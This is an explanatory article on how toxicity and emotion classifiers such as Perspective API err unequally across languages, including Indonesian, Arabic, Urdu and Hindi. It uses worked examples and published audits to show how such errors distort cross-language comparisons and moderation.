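# Language bias in automated toxicity and emotion classifiers, and its effect on the moderation of Indonesian, Arabic, Urdu and Hindi content

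## What toxicity and emotion classifiers measure, and in which languages

A toxicity classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, an estimate of how likely people are to see the text as toxic. An emotion classifier labels text with emotions such as anger or joy. Social scientists use both to study online conversation. News sites and platforms use toxicity scores to pick out comments for moderators, and AI companies use them to filter the text on which they train language models. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017.

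Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 comments under news videos in each of Indonesian, Arabic, Urdu and Hindi, and scores them with a toxicity classifier. In Hindi, 9% of comments score above 0.7, compared with 4% in each of the other languages. This shows that Hindi comment sections are more toxic only if the four samples are comparable, "toxic" refers to the same sort of remark in each language, and a score of 0.7 means the same thing in each language. If the classifier errs more often in one language, or in a different direction, the gap may come from the classifier. Statisticians call this differential measurement error, which means that the size or direction of the error depends on a variable in the analysis, here the language of the text.

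Those percentages are invented, but researchers do publish such rankings. *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a multilingual test of language models by the American AI institute Ai2, used average Perspective scores to compare the toxicity of the models' output across languages. Hindi and Czech scored highest, and Russian and Dutch lowest. Ai2 linked high toxicity in a language to a shortage of good training data in that language. That may be right, but Perspective was also trained on data whose amount and quality vary by language, so the ranking could partly reflect differences in how Perspective scores each language.

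### From a text to a score

Toxicity classifiers learn from human ratings. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, Jigsaw showed most comments in one public dataset to between 3 and 10 people, and a few to thousands. If 7 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a model trained on the data should predict 70%. Developers adjust the model until its predictions come close to the raters' votes, then apply it to comments that no rater has seen. Early documentation from Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, said the score reflects how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic.

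Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Guardians*, their test of moderation tools on German newspaper comments, that Perspective API's current model is a Charformer. A Charformer reads individual characters and learns which groups of them to treat as units, so one model can handle many languages and spellings. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critical survey of the tool's use in research, that the model gets no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation leaves out.

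Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, describes the toxicity score as a probability. A score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would see the comment as toxic. Researchers have accepted this interpretation. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for instance, interprets 0.7 as 7 people out of 10. Hartmann and colleagues reject this interpretation because Jigsaw normalises the scores on a set of texts that is half toxic and half harmless, a very different mix from real comment sections.

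The difference is large. Suppose a score of 0.7 is exactly right on the balanced set, so that texts with this score include 7 toxic ones for every 3 harmless ones. Now move to a comment section where one comment in ten is toxic. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones nine to one, so the 3 harmless texts become 27, and the toxic share at that score drops to 7 in 34, or about 0.21. In general, if *s* is the score and *π* the share of toxic texts in the new collection, the probability that a text with that score is toxic is

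*sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *π*)),

provided that toxic and harmless texts otherwise score as they did on the balanced set.

For *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) drew 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election, spread evenly over Perspective's range of scores, and had five annotators label each one. They then fitted a curve from the score to the probability that a majority would call the tweet toxic. A score of 0.7 matched a probability of about 0.2. This agrees with the arithmetic above partly by luck, since election tweets differ from Perspective's training comments in other ways too. The scores ranked the tweets by toxicity far better than they estimated the probability of it, so a tweet with twice the score was not twice as likely to be toxic. The curve was fitted to English tweets about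 one election, and Hindi or Arabic comments may not follow it.

### From a score to a decision

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to comment software for news sites, gives a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores higher, the software warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, the software hides it and sends it to a human moderator, who accepts or rejects it. Conversation AI recommended this kind of assistance and advised against fully automated moderation, saying the models make too many errors.

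Researchers rarely have a moderator to review flagged text, and they disagree on the threshold for counting text as toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used collection of sentence openings for testing language models, set it at 0.5. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online advice about technology-facilitated abuse, used the same threshold, citing earlier papers. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), on political podcasts, used 0.7, and *The Constant in HATE* (2024), which compares toxicity across languages on Reddit, used 0.75. Both cite Perspective's documentation for their thresholds, but Vidgen and colleagues give the recommended figure as 0.8.

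In the British election data, one candidate, Ivan Lewis, received 2 tweets that scored above 0.8 and 10 that scored above 0.7. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 multiplied the apparent abuse by five, even though the language and classifier stayed the same. If equally rude comments score 0.1 higher in Hindi than in Arabic, a shared threshold can distort a comparison between the two languages in the same way.

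### Toxicity, hate speech and offensive language

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Besides the main toxicity score, the service offers scores, which it calls attributes, for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language.

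The definition has problems even in English. It requires both rudeness and driving people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions to raters require only one of the two. They also cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, which suggests that toxicity keeps some readers around. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023), in *On the definition of toxicity in NLP*, object that the definition offers no way to quantify toxicity and relies on subjective cultural terms. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 people, who differed in what they considered toxic.

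Cultural terms cause more trouble across languages. Hindi, Urdu and Indonesian have more and less respectful words for "you", and the wrong choice can be an insult that is lost in English translation. A rater has to know the language well and understand the customs of the people who write it to notice the insult.

Hate speech is narrower than toxicity in one respect, because it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sexuality. Offensive language covers swearing, vulgarity and insults, whatever the target, so it includes swearing at a late bus, which may bother nobody. These categories only partly overlap. "Your article is lazy rubbish" is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but is not hate speech. A calm, polite sentence arguing that a religious minority should lose the vote is hate speech by most definitions, but a classifier that relies on rude words could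 easily miss it.

Datasets mix these categories. The German newspaper guidelines that Weber and colleagues used count vulgar language and ordinary insults as hate speech. *The Constant in HATE* gave GPT-4 a definition of toxicity that includes propaganda. So a classifier may do better on an Arabic test set than on an Indonesian one because the people who built the two sets defined the label differently.

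### Perceived emotion and multilingual models

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a collection of labelled texts in 28 languages, defines its target as perceived emotion, meaning the emotion that most people think the speaker might have felt. Emotion classifiers do not detect what the writer actually felt. The *BRIGHTER* annotators could choose any number of six emotions (anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise) or mark the text neutral, and they rated the intensity of each emotion from 0 (absent) through 1 (low) to 3 (high). A classifier trained on such data can return several labels for one text, while others return only the most likely emotion, so their outputs are not directly comparable.

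An emotion counts as present in a text if at least two annotators chose it and the average intensity over all annotators exceeds 0.5. Three people labelled each Indonesian text, so two votes of "low" and one of "absent" average 0.67, and the emotion counts as present. Four or five people labelled each Hindi text, so two votes of "low" with the rest "absent" average only 0.5 or 0.4, and the emotion does not count. The threshold for faint emotions is therefore slightly higher in Hindi before a classifier is involved.

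Few languages have enough labelled text to train a classifier from scratch, so researchers start from multilingual models. Multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google released in 2018, learned from unlabelled text in about a hundred languages by predicting words that its developers had hidden. XLM-R is a later model of the same kind. This training tends to give similar internal representations to words that people use in similar ways, even across languages. Researchers then train the model further on labelled examples, perhaps only in English. If "furious" and the Indonesian "marah" have similar representations, the model may also recognise anger in Indonesian. Using a classifier in a language absent from its labelled training data is called zero-shot transfer.

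Muhammad and colleagues trained models on all the languages of a family except one, then tested them on the language they had left out. They had little choice for Indonesian because their collection has no Indonesian training data. Its 1,007 Indonesian texts are split into 156 for development and 851 for testing.

### Measures of accuracy

Researchers check how often a classifier is right by comparing its output with labels from people who know the language. For example, 100 of 1,000 comments might be toxic, and the classifier might flag 120 comments, 80 of which are toxic.

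- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of harmless texts that it leaves unflagged: 860 of 900, or 0.96.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic: 80 of 120, or 0.67.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, here 0.73. With several categories, macro F1 is the plain average: an F1 of 0.9 for joy and 0.3 for disgust gives 0.6.

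All of these change with the threshold, but AUC and average precision depend only on the order of the scores. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two toxic comments score 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the toxic comment scores higher in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. It is the mean of the precision values at each toxic text, counting down from the highest score. In this example, the precision is 1/2 at the first toxic comment and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.58.

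Adding 40 harmless comments that all score below 0.1 raises the AUC to 0.98 but leaves the average precision at 0.58. Average precision is the better guide because toxic comments are rare in most places, so a classifier can have an excellent AUC even when much of what it ranks highest is harmless.

AUC also does not reflect a uniform shift in scores. If every Hindi score rose by 0.2, the Hindi AUC would stay the same because the comments would keep their order, but many more of them would pass a threshold of 0.7. Equally high AUCs in Hindi and Arabic therefore do not justify comparing the share of comments above a threshold in each language.

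### Perspective's languages and its closure

By its own count, Perspective supports 18 languages, including Indonesian, Arabic, Hindi and Hinglish, but not Urdu. The others are Chinese, Japanese, Korean and eleven European languages (English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Dutch, Swedish, Polish, Czech and Russian). Hinglish is Hindi mixed with English, often written in Latin letters. It is an example of code-mixing, the use of two languages in one text.

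The researcher with comments in four languages therefore could not have scored all of them directly with Perspective. When Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through the service, the failed requests clustered in languages it does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For Urdu, the researcher would have to translate the comments first or use another classifier, and either way the Urdu figure would be measured differently from the other three. Language-detection software may also mistake Urdu in Latin letters for Hinglish, in which case the researcher may receive a score without any warning that something went wrong.

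Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

Perspective's scores will still matter for years. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other classifiers, 61 to grade language models, 50 to measure online discourse, and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 critiqued the tool. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that developers were turning to Perspective to protect their generative models, a use its makers did not have in mind in 2017. Google and DeepMind are among the companies that have removed text from training data because Perspective flagged it. Other researchers trained new classifiers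 on Perspective's labels and then graded them against Perspective, so a new classifier can copy Perspective's errors in a language and still score well.

Perspective's scores are not consistent over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without public version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the texts of *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023 and found average toxicity 34% lower than at the dataset's release. If one study scored Indonesian comments in 2020 and another scored Hindi comments in 2023, a difference in their scores could come from the language, the model version or both. After the closure, nobody will be able to rescore the texts to check. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts, all from between May and August 2026, as a fixed point of comparison.

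Jigsaw's definition will also remain in use after the service ends. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) repeats it almost word for word in its instructions to language models for rating comments from 0 to 100.

### Low-resource languages with many speakers

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little labelled text for training and testing classifiers, regardless of how many people speak it. Urdu has more than 200 million speakers, including those who use it as a second language, but Perspective never supported it. Swedish and Czech, with roughly 10 million speakers each, are on Perspective's list of supported languages.

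In the archive that Hartmann and colleagues built, the largest English dataset, Civil Comments, has 1,968,756 texts. The Indonesian hate speech collection has 14,184, about 140 times fewer, and a multilingual collection for India has 14,095.

The label also depends on the task and the variety of the language. Arabic has 447,561 texts in the same archive, and Muhammad and colleagues count it among the high-resource languages for emotion recognition. But to get suitable text in Algerian Arabic, which people mainly speak rather than write, they had to commission a translation of a French novel. Researchers who report that a classifier "works in Arabic" should therefore specify the variety.

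## Theory: how unequal error rates distort a comparison between languages

The share of comments that a classifier flags is rarely the share that is toxic. Epidemiologists, who have the same problem with medical tests, call the share of positive results the apparent prevalence and the share of people who really have the disease the true prevalence. A classifier's flags likewise include toxic comments that it has caught and harmless comments that it has flagged by mistake:

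*apparent prevalence* = *true prevalence* × *sensitivity* + (1 − *true prevalence*) × (1 − *specificity*).

In a hypothetical example, languages A and B each have 10,000 comments, of which 500 (5%) are toxic and 9,500 are harmless. In A, the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, so it flags 400 toxic comments and 190 harmless ones, or 5.9% of the total. In B, its sensitivity is 0.50 and its specificity 0.95, so it flags 250 toxic comments and 475 harmless ones, or 7.25%. Judged by the share of comments flagged, B appears about 23% more toxic than A, although both have the same share of toxic comments.

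This happens even though the classifier misses more of the toxic comments in B. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1, so a small drop in specificity outweighs a large drop in sensitivity. The classifier makes 150 fewer correct flags in B than in A, but 285 more wrong ones.

Errors can also hide a real difference. Suppose now that 10% of the comments in B are toxic, twice the share in A, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.99 in B. Out of 10,000 comments, it flags 400 of the 1,000 toxic ones and 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones, or 4.9% of the total, so B looks less toxic than A.

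| | Truly toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 5% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 5.9% | 68% |
| Language B, first case | 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 7.25% | 34% |
| Language B, second case | 10% | 0.40 | 0.99 | 4.9% | 82% |

The last column matters most to moderators. If a platform removes whatever the classifier flags, about a third of its removals in A are of harmless comments. In the first case for B, the share is about two thirds, and half of the toxic comments stay up, compared with a fifth in A, so speakers of B suffer more wrongful removals and also see more abuse. In the second case, the precision of 82% would look good in a transparency report, but 600 of the 1,000 toxic comments stay up.

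Overall accuracy, the share of comments that the classifier labels correctly, is a poor way to detect this distortion. In the first case, it is 97% in A and 93% in B. A program that never flagged anything would score 95% in both.

### Why the direction of the distortion is hard to guess

The formula is easier to interpret in another form:

*apparent prevalence* = (1 − *specificity*) + *true prevalence* × (*sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1).

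The term 1 − *specificity* is the share of comments that the classifier would flag if none were toxic. With the rates of the first case, it is 2% in A and 5% in B. Each extra percentage point of real toxicity adds 0.78 points to the flagged share in A but only 0.45 in B. If the two languages are equally toxic, B therefore looks worse than A when less than about 9% of comments are toxic, and better above that level. For example, if 20% of comments were toxic in both languages, the classifier would flag 17.6% in A and 14% in B. A researcher who finds that a tool overstates toxicity in B on a calm forum cannot assume that it does so on a hostile one.

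Equal error rates distort the comparison less. With A's rates in both languages, true shares of 5% and 10% appear as 5.9% and 9.8%, so the order is right but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.9. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, an economics paper on errors in yes/no data, cites the general result that if the errors are unrelated to the other variables, observed effects differ from the true ones in proportion to the sum of the two error rates. Here those rates are 0.20 and 0.02, so the gap shrinks by 22%.

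A larger sample does not correct the distortion caused by unequal error rates. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that it does among five myths about measurement error. With 10,000 comments per language, the false gap of 1.35 points between A and B has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.0 points, so it is already statistically significant. With a million comments per language, the interval narrows to about 1.3 to 1.4 points, which makes the researcher more certain of a difference that does not exist.

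The flagged share alone cannot show which case applies, because it depends on three unknowns. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, faced this problem with 12,933 chatbot answers about brands in English and seven Central and Eastern European languages. An XLM-R-based sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, neutral or negative, marked 36.5% of the English answers as negative but only 0.7% of the others. English was the only one of the eight languages in the classifier's documented sentiment training data.

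The chatbots may really have been harsher in English. If their answers were equally negative in every language and the classifier raised no false alarms, its sensitivity in the other languages would have to be about a fiftieth of its sensitivity in English to explain the gap. That difference is extreme, so a mixture of causes seems more likely. But nobody had labelled the answers by hand, so Żatuchin rightly declines to say how much of the gap comes from the classifier.

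### Random, systematic and differential error

How much harm an error does depends on what it is related to. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, define the main kinds for regression, a method that explains an outcome by one or more predictors:

- Random (nonsystematic) error is noise around the true value, unrelated to the other variables.
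- Error in an outcome is systematic when it is correlated with a predictor.
- Error in a predictor is differential when, given the other predictors, it still depends on the outcome.

They also use "systematic" as a general term for both non-random kinds. When a researcher asks which language has more toxic comments, toxicity is the outcome and language the predictor, so they would call unequal error rates systematic. Epidemiologists use "differential" more widely. For van Smeden and colleagues, error in an outcome is nondifferential only if it is independent of the true value of the exposure, the predictor whose effect they want to know. For a yes/no label, that means sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group. Error rates that differ between languages are therefore differential in this wider sense. Economists express the idea by letting error rates depend on other variables,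 as *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025) does for survey answers about public programmes. If language is one of those variables, each language has its own false-positive and false-negative rate.

Random error weakens the estimated relationship in a linear regression with a single predictor, but it may not do so when a model has several predictors or is non-linear. Many researchers expect it only to weaken a relationship, so they worry little about it and assume that if they find an effect despite the noise, the true effect must be even larger. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call this a widespread misconception.

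Suppose 10% of readers leave a discussion after a harmless comment and 50% after a toxic one, whatever the topic. Among comments on politics 30% are toxic, and among comments on sport 10%. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 on both topics, and its errors are unrelated to what readers do. Of the unflagged comments, 12.5% of those on politics are toxic, compared with 3.6% of those on sport. Readers therefore leave after 15% of unflagged political comments and 11.4% of unflagged sport comments. A regression on the flag and the topic would show that political comments make readers more likely to leave, although the topic has no effect. If the two groups of comments differed in language instead of topic, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity in both would produce a false effect of language in the same way.

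In a non-linear model, the same error rates can distort results by different amounts. Suppose anonymity doubles the share of toxic comments, from 1% to 2% on a quiet forum and from 20% to 40% on a rough one. With A's error rates, the flagged share rises from 2.8% to 3.6% on the quiet forum and from 17.6% to 33.2% on the rough one. A model that works in ratios would estimate that anonymity raises toxicity by 28% on the quiet forum and 89% on the rough one. The true increase is 100% on both, so the apparent difference between the forums comes entirely from classification errors.

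*Bias magnification in ecologic studies* shows that nondifferential error in a yes/no exposure weakens its apparent effect in data on individuals but exaggerates it in data on group averages. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic in one forum and 10% in another, and the forums lose 10% and 15% of their readers each month, respectively. Each additional percentage point of toxicity then corresponds to one additional point of reader loss. The classifier shrinks the toxicity gap to 3.9 points but leaves the gap in reader loss at 5, so each additional point of measured toxicity appears to correspond to 1.3 points of reader loss. Studies that compare countries or language communities by their average toxicity risk the same exaggeration.

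### A false finding from an accurate classifier

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also tested what such errors do to findings from real data. They used 448,000 English comments from Civil Comments. Annotators had labelled each comment for toxicity and for whether it disclosed an identity such as race or ethnicity. In November 2022 they obtained Perspective's classifications for the same comments. Measured against the majority of annotators' labels, Perspective had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79. It wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, but the correlation was 0.121, small enough for many researchers to ignore.

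They then tested whether toxicity depends on the number of likes a comment receives and on identity disclosure. With the annotators' labels, likes had no detectable effect. With Perspective's labels, likes had a small negative effect, so a researcher would have reported that comments with more likes are less toxic. In a second regression, which used toxicity as one of the predictors of identity disclosure, Perspective's labels could instead have led a researcher to dismiss a direct link between likes and disclosure.

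The false effect of likes was small, and with 448,000 comments even tiny effects are detectable. But the conditions favoured Perspective, since the comments were in English and came from a dataset that Jigsaw itself had released. In a multilingual study, the errors could correlate with language as they did here with identity disclosure, and that correlation may well exceed 0.121.

Their simulations suggest that the pattern of a classifier's errors can matter more than their number. A simulated classifier with 72% accuracy and random errors pulled the estimated effect of a predictor towards zero. Another was slightly more accurate, at 74%, but its errors depended on the outcome, and the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

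Researchers seldom deal with the problem. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used machine learning to classify text. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, 19% said that misclassification might introduce error, and one corrected for that error. Nine in ten reported simple statistics such as proportions, the kind of figure the formula for apparent prevalence describes.

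A single accuracy figure for a multilingual dataset can mislead. In the first case above, the pooled sensitivity for A and B is 0.65, which is wrong for both languages. Readers need the sensitivity and specificity for each language to see the problem, but reporting these doesn't correct the published percentages. Correcting them requires hand-labelled samples.

### Whether the concept means the same in both languages

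People who call a classifier biased against a language may mean that it makes more mistakes in that language than in others, judged by what the language's speakers consider toxic. They may also mean that "toxic" covers different remarks in different languages, so that even a perfect classifier would give misleading comparisons. Evidence about one of these problems is of little use in assessing the other.

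In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, the abstract thing a researcher wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the observable stand-in. Height is a simple construct because people largely agree on what it is. They note that both men and women overstate their height on dating sites, but men do so more often and by more. A researcher who took the profiles at face value would overestimate the height gap between men and women. This error depends on the group, and measuring people's height directly would remove it.

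The problem in their example from American health care is harder to fix. Hospitals used models to pick patients for extra care, assuming that those with the greatest needs would benefit most. Many of these models used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, but patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, a smaller share than their health would justify. More accurate predictions of cost would not have solved this, because cost was a poor measure of need.

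Studies of toxicity usually treat a vote among raters as the correct label. Suppose raters in language A call mild swearing toxic and raters in language B do not. A classifier that matched the raters perfectly in both languages, with a sensitivity and specificity of 1, would still report more toxicity in A for identical conversations. The comparison is sound if the research question is how often people meet remarks that their own community finds toxic, but not if it is which community swears and insults more.

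Samples hand-labelled by native speakers measure a classifier's errors against the local standard, so they cannot show whether standards differ between languages. To find that out, researchers need a common reference, such as bilingual raters who judge comments in both languages by the same written rules. Jacobs and Wallach accept that people will keep disagreeing about what some constructs mean, and ask researchers to state which meaning they have adopted.

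### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have long faced this difficulty with translated questionnaires. They call the condition for a fair comparison measurement invariance. As *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias scores for language models, puts the principle, scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if the test measures the same thing in both. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, set out the standard model. A person's answer to a question is

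*y* = *ν* + *λf* + *ε*,

where *f* is the trait that the question should measure and *ε* is noise. The intercept *ν* is the expected answer from someone whose trait is at zero, and the loading *λ* is how much the answer rises with each unit of the trait. Both can differ between groups, which gives three levels of invariance:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the trait in every group. Where it fails, the groups' scores may reflect different constructs, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* rules out any comparison of them.
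- Metric invariance also requires the same *λ* in every group. Researchers can then compare how the trait relates to other variables.
- Scalar invariance requires the same *λ* and the same *ν*. Only then can researchers compare averages.

Rankings of languages by toxicity compare averages, so they need scalar invariance, which is hard to achieve even with questionnaires. Zercher and colleagues tested three questions about equality, tolerance and care for nature on 173,071 respondents to the European Social Survey. They divided the respondents into 90 groups, one for each of 15 countries in each of six survey rounds. Under the traditional test, averages were comparable for only 37 groups. A more lenient test, which allows small differences in *ν* and *λ*, raised the number to 73. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* (2026) found metric but not scalar invariance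 between Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples, so correlations were comparable but averages had to be compared with caution.

A toxicity score can serve as *y*, with the comment's toxicity as *f*. But the standard test requires several questions about the same trait, and a toxicity score is a single number. Perspective's other scores, such as those for insult and threat, are poor substitutes for separate questions because they come from the same system and probably share many of its errors. Researchers therefore need outside evidence, such as labels from people who read both languages.

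Some recent multilingual studies address this problem. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026), which compares classified posts with survey answers, warns that its country rankings may mix real differences with uneven classifier performance and local customs about what people express in public. It uses country averages, which cannot test invariance. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how people express grievances, starts from fixed definitions of 22 categories, which native speakers translated into Dutch, German, Italian and French. It reports results for each language and pools languages only where invariance holds.

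### What a language indicator removes

Researchers who suspect that scores differ by language often add a language indicator to their regression, a variable that is 1 for comments in B and 0 for comments in A. This adjusts for a difference in *ν*. If every score in B is 0.2 too high, the indicator's coefficient absorbs the 0.2 and the other coefficients stay correct. The researcher can still test whether political videos attract more toxic comments than sport videos. But the indicator's coefficient combines the 0.2 with any real difference between the languages, so it cannot show which language's comments are more toxic.

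The language indicator does not correct for a difference in *λ*, or in sensitivity. Suppose that the first pair of error rates applies and that 5% of comments under sport videos and 10% under political videos are toxic in both languages. Between sport and political videos, the flagged share rises by 3.9 points in A (from 5.9% to 9.8%) and by 2.25 points in B (from 7.25% to 9.5%). B's flagged share is therefore 1.35 points above A's under sport videos but 0.3 points below it under political ones, so no single constant can remove both gaps. With equal samples and a single effect of politics for both languages, the indicator's coefficient is the average of the two gaps, about 0.5 points, and the regression estimates the effect of politics at about 3.1 points instead of the true 5.

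The researcher might then add an interaction term to let the effect of politics differ by language. The results would then suggest that politics coarsens discussion less in B. That would be false, but the researcher could not distinguish it from a real cultural difference using the regression output alone.

Even a constant shift in scores between languages becomes a difference in both sensitivity and specificity once the researcher applies a threshold. An indicator variable for language cannot remove this difference.

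Thresholds can also produce unequal error rates when the noise is equal. Van Smeden and colleagues warn of this problem when any continuous measurement is cut into categories. Suppose toxic comments should score 0.9 in language A and 0.75 in language B, where the insults are milder, and that noise adds or subtracts 0.1 equally often in both. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags every toxic comment in A, because their scores are 0.8 or 1.0. In B the scores are 0.65 or 0.85, so it misses half of the toxic comments.

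## Tests of Perspective API: the developer's figures and outside audits

The fullest public figures on Perspective's accuracy by language come from its developer, Jigsaw. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran et al., 2022) describes the multilingual model that Jigsaw put into service on 9 December 2021 and reports its AUC in twelve languages. Outside researchers have since tested the service in other ways, mostly without access to the model or its training data.

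### Jigsaw's figures for twelve languages

The model, a Charformer, reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. At each position, it scores blocks of one to four bytes by their estimated usefulness and uses the scores to compute a weighted average of the blocks. The rest of the network processes these averages much as other models process words or parts of words. A block covers less text in Arabic or Hindi than in English because Arabic and Hindi letters take up more bytes.

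Jigsaw first trained the model to fill in missing stretches of text. Half of that text came from a public multilingual collection and half from a private collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages. Jigsaw then trained it to predict toxicity from 38 million labelled records. The records cover all 18 of Perspective's languages, with a few examples from others, but are heavily skewed towards English.

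The test set has 1.3 million records, spread roughly evenly over twelve languages, so chance cannot explain a gap of several points between two languages. The use of translated comments is a bigger concern. Jigsaw took comments that clients had sent to Perspective, translated at least some of them into other languages, and had people label them. Lees and colleagues do not report how much of the Arabic or Indonesian test set is translated, or whether the raters read the original comments or the translations. Part of the Indonesian result may therefore measure how well the model scores translated comments, which can differ considerably from what Indonesians write to each other.

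The table gives the AUCs for the languages most relevant here, with Portuguese for comparison. The in-house mBERT is Jigsaw's own version of multilingual BERT, trained on the same private comments and labels.

| Language | AUC, new model | AUC, in-house mBERT | Model in service after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.977 | 0.982 | Earlier English model (AUC 0.974) |
| Hinglish | 0.968 | 0.832 | New model |
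| Arabic | 0.908 | 0.762 | New model |
| Portuguese | 0.888 | 0.878 | Earlier model |
| Indonesian | 0.819 | 0.812 | New model |
| Hindi in Devanagari | Not tested | Not tested | New model |

Indonesian has the lowest AUC of the twelve languages. When a harmless Indonesian comment is paired with a toxic one, the harmless comment gets the higher toxicity score in 18% of pairs, compared with 9% in Arabic and 2% in English.

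A rough calculation shows how this affects the share of toxic comments caught. It assumes that toxic and harmless scores, after some rescaling, form two bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold in each language is set so that the classifier flags 5% of harmless comments. The classifier would then catch about 88% of toxic comments in English, 59% in Arabic and 36% in Indonesian. The real curves surely have other shapes, so these percentages indicate only the approximate size of the problem.

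The classifiers' errors in Arabic and Indonesian seem to have different causes. Replacing the in-house mBERT with the new model raised the AUC by 0.146 in Arabic but by only 0.007 in Indonesian, where all five models that Lees and colleagues trained scored between 0.761 and 0.819. When such different designs score so similarly, the data are more likely than the designs to be limiting performance. There may be too few Indonesian training examples, or the labels may be noisy. If raters labelled an English comment whose insult was then lost in translation, no classifier could recover the label from the Indonesian text.

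Hindi in its usual script, Devanagari, is the only one of the ten newly launched languages without a published AUC. Jigsaw trained the model on Hindi and offered Hindi support to the public, but left the language out of the test set. The Hinglish figure is a poor substitute, because the model can use its English training on Hinglish in a way it can't on Devanagari text.

Jigsaw also published model cards, short documents on how a developer built and tested a model. No later card with separate results for Arabic, Indonesian or Hindi appears to be public. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions for each language, its annotation guidelines and its remaining score distributions.

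Lees and colleagues ran two further tests relevant to these languages. For the first, native speakers wrote template sentences in twelve languages, and filling their slots with identity terms produced about 2 million examples. Most results were above 0.7 on measures similar to AUC. But for some Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the model rated a toxic sentence without the word as more toxic than a harmless sentence with it at most half the time, which is no better than chance.

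The other test used 32,196 comments in which at least two languages each made up a quarter or more of the text. Hinglish appeared in 26% of them, Indonesian in 20% and Arabic in 2%, nearly always alongside English. The new model reached an AUC of 0.902, and the earlier service 0.716. The earlier service's low score was expected, because it did not support many of these languages and fell back on its English model. An AUC of 0.902 is a good result for mixed-language text, which classifiers often misjudge, and it is the best published evidence in Perspective's favour for Indonesians who mix their language with English.

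### An independent test in Portuguese

The developer's figure for Portuguese differs widely from an outside one. *A Change in Perspective* (Buzelin, Aquino and colleagues, June 2024) tested Perspective on two existing collections of tweets, one Portuguese and one English. The researchers removed toxic tweets from the English collection until both had about 3.7 harmless tweets for each toxic one. The AUC was 0.942 in English and 0.744 in Portuguese. Even with the threshold that gave the best F1 in each language, Perspective caught 74% of the toxic English tweets and 40% of the Portuguese ones.

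Precision in Portuguese was 0.48, so just over half of the flags were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.9%, below the 78.7% that a program would have scored by never flagging anything.

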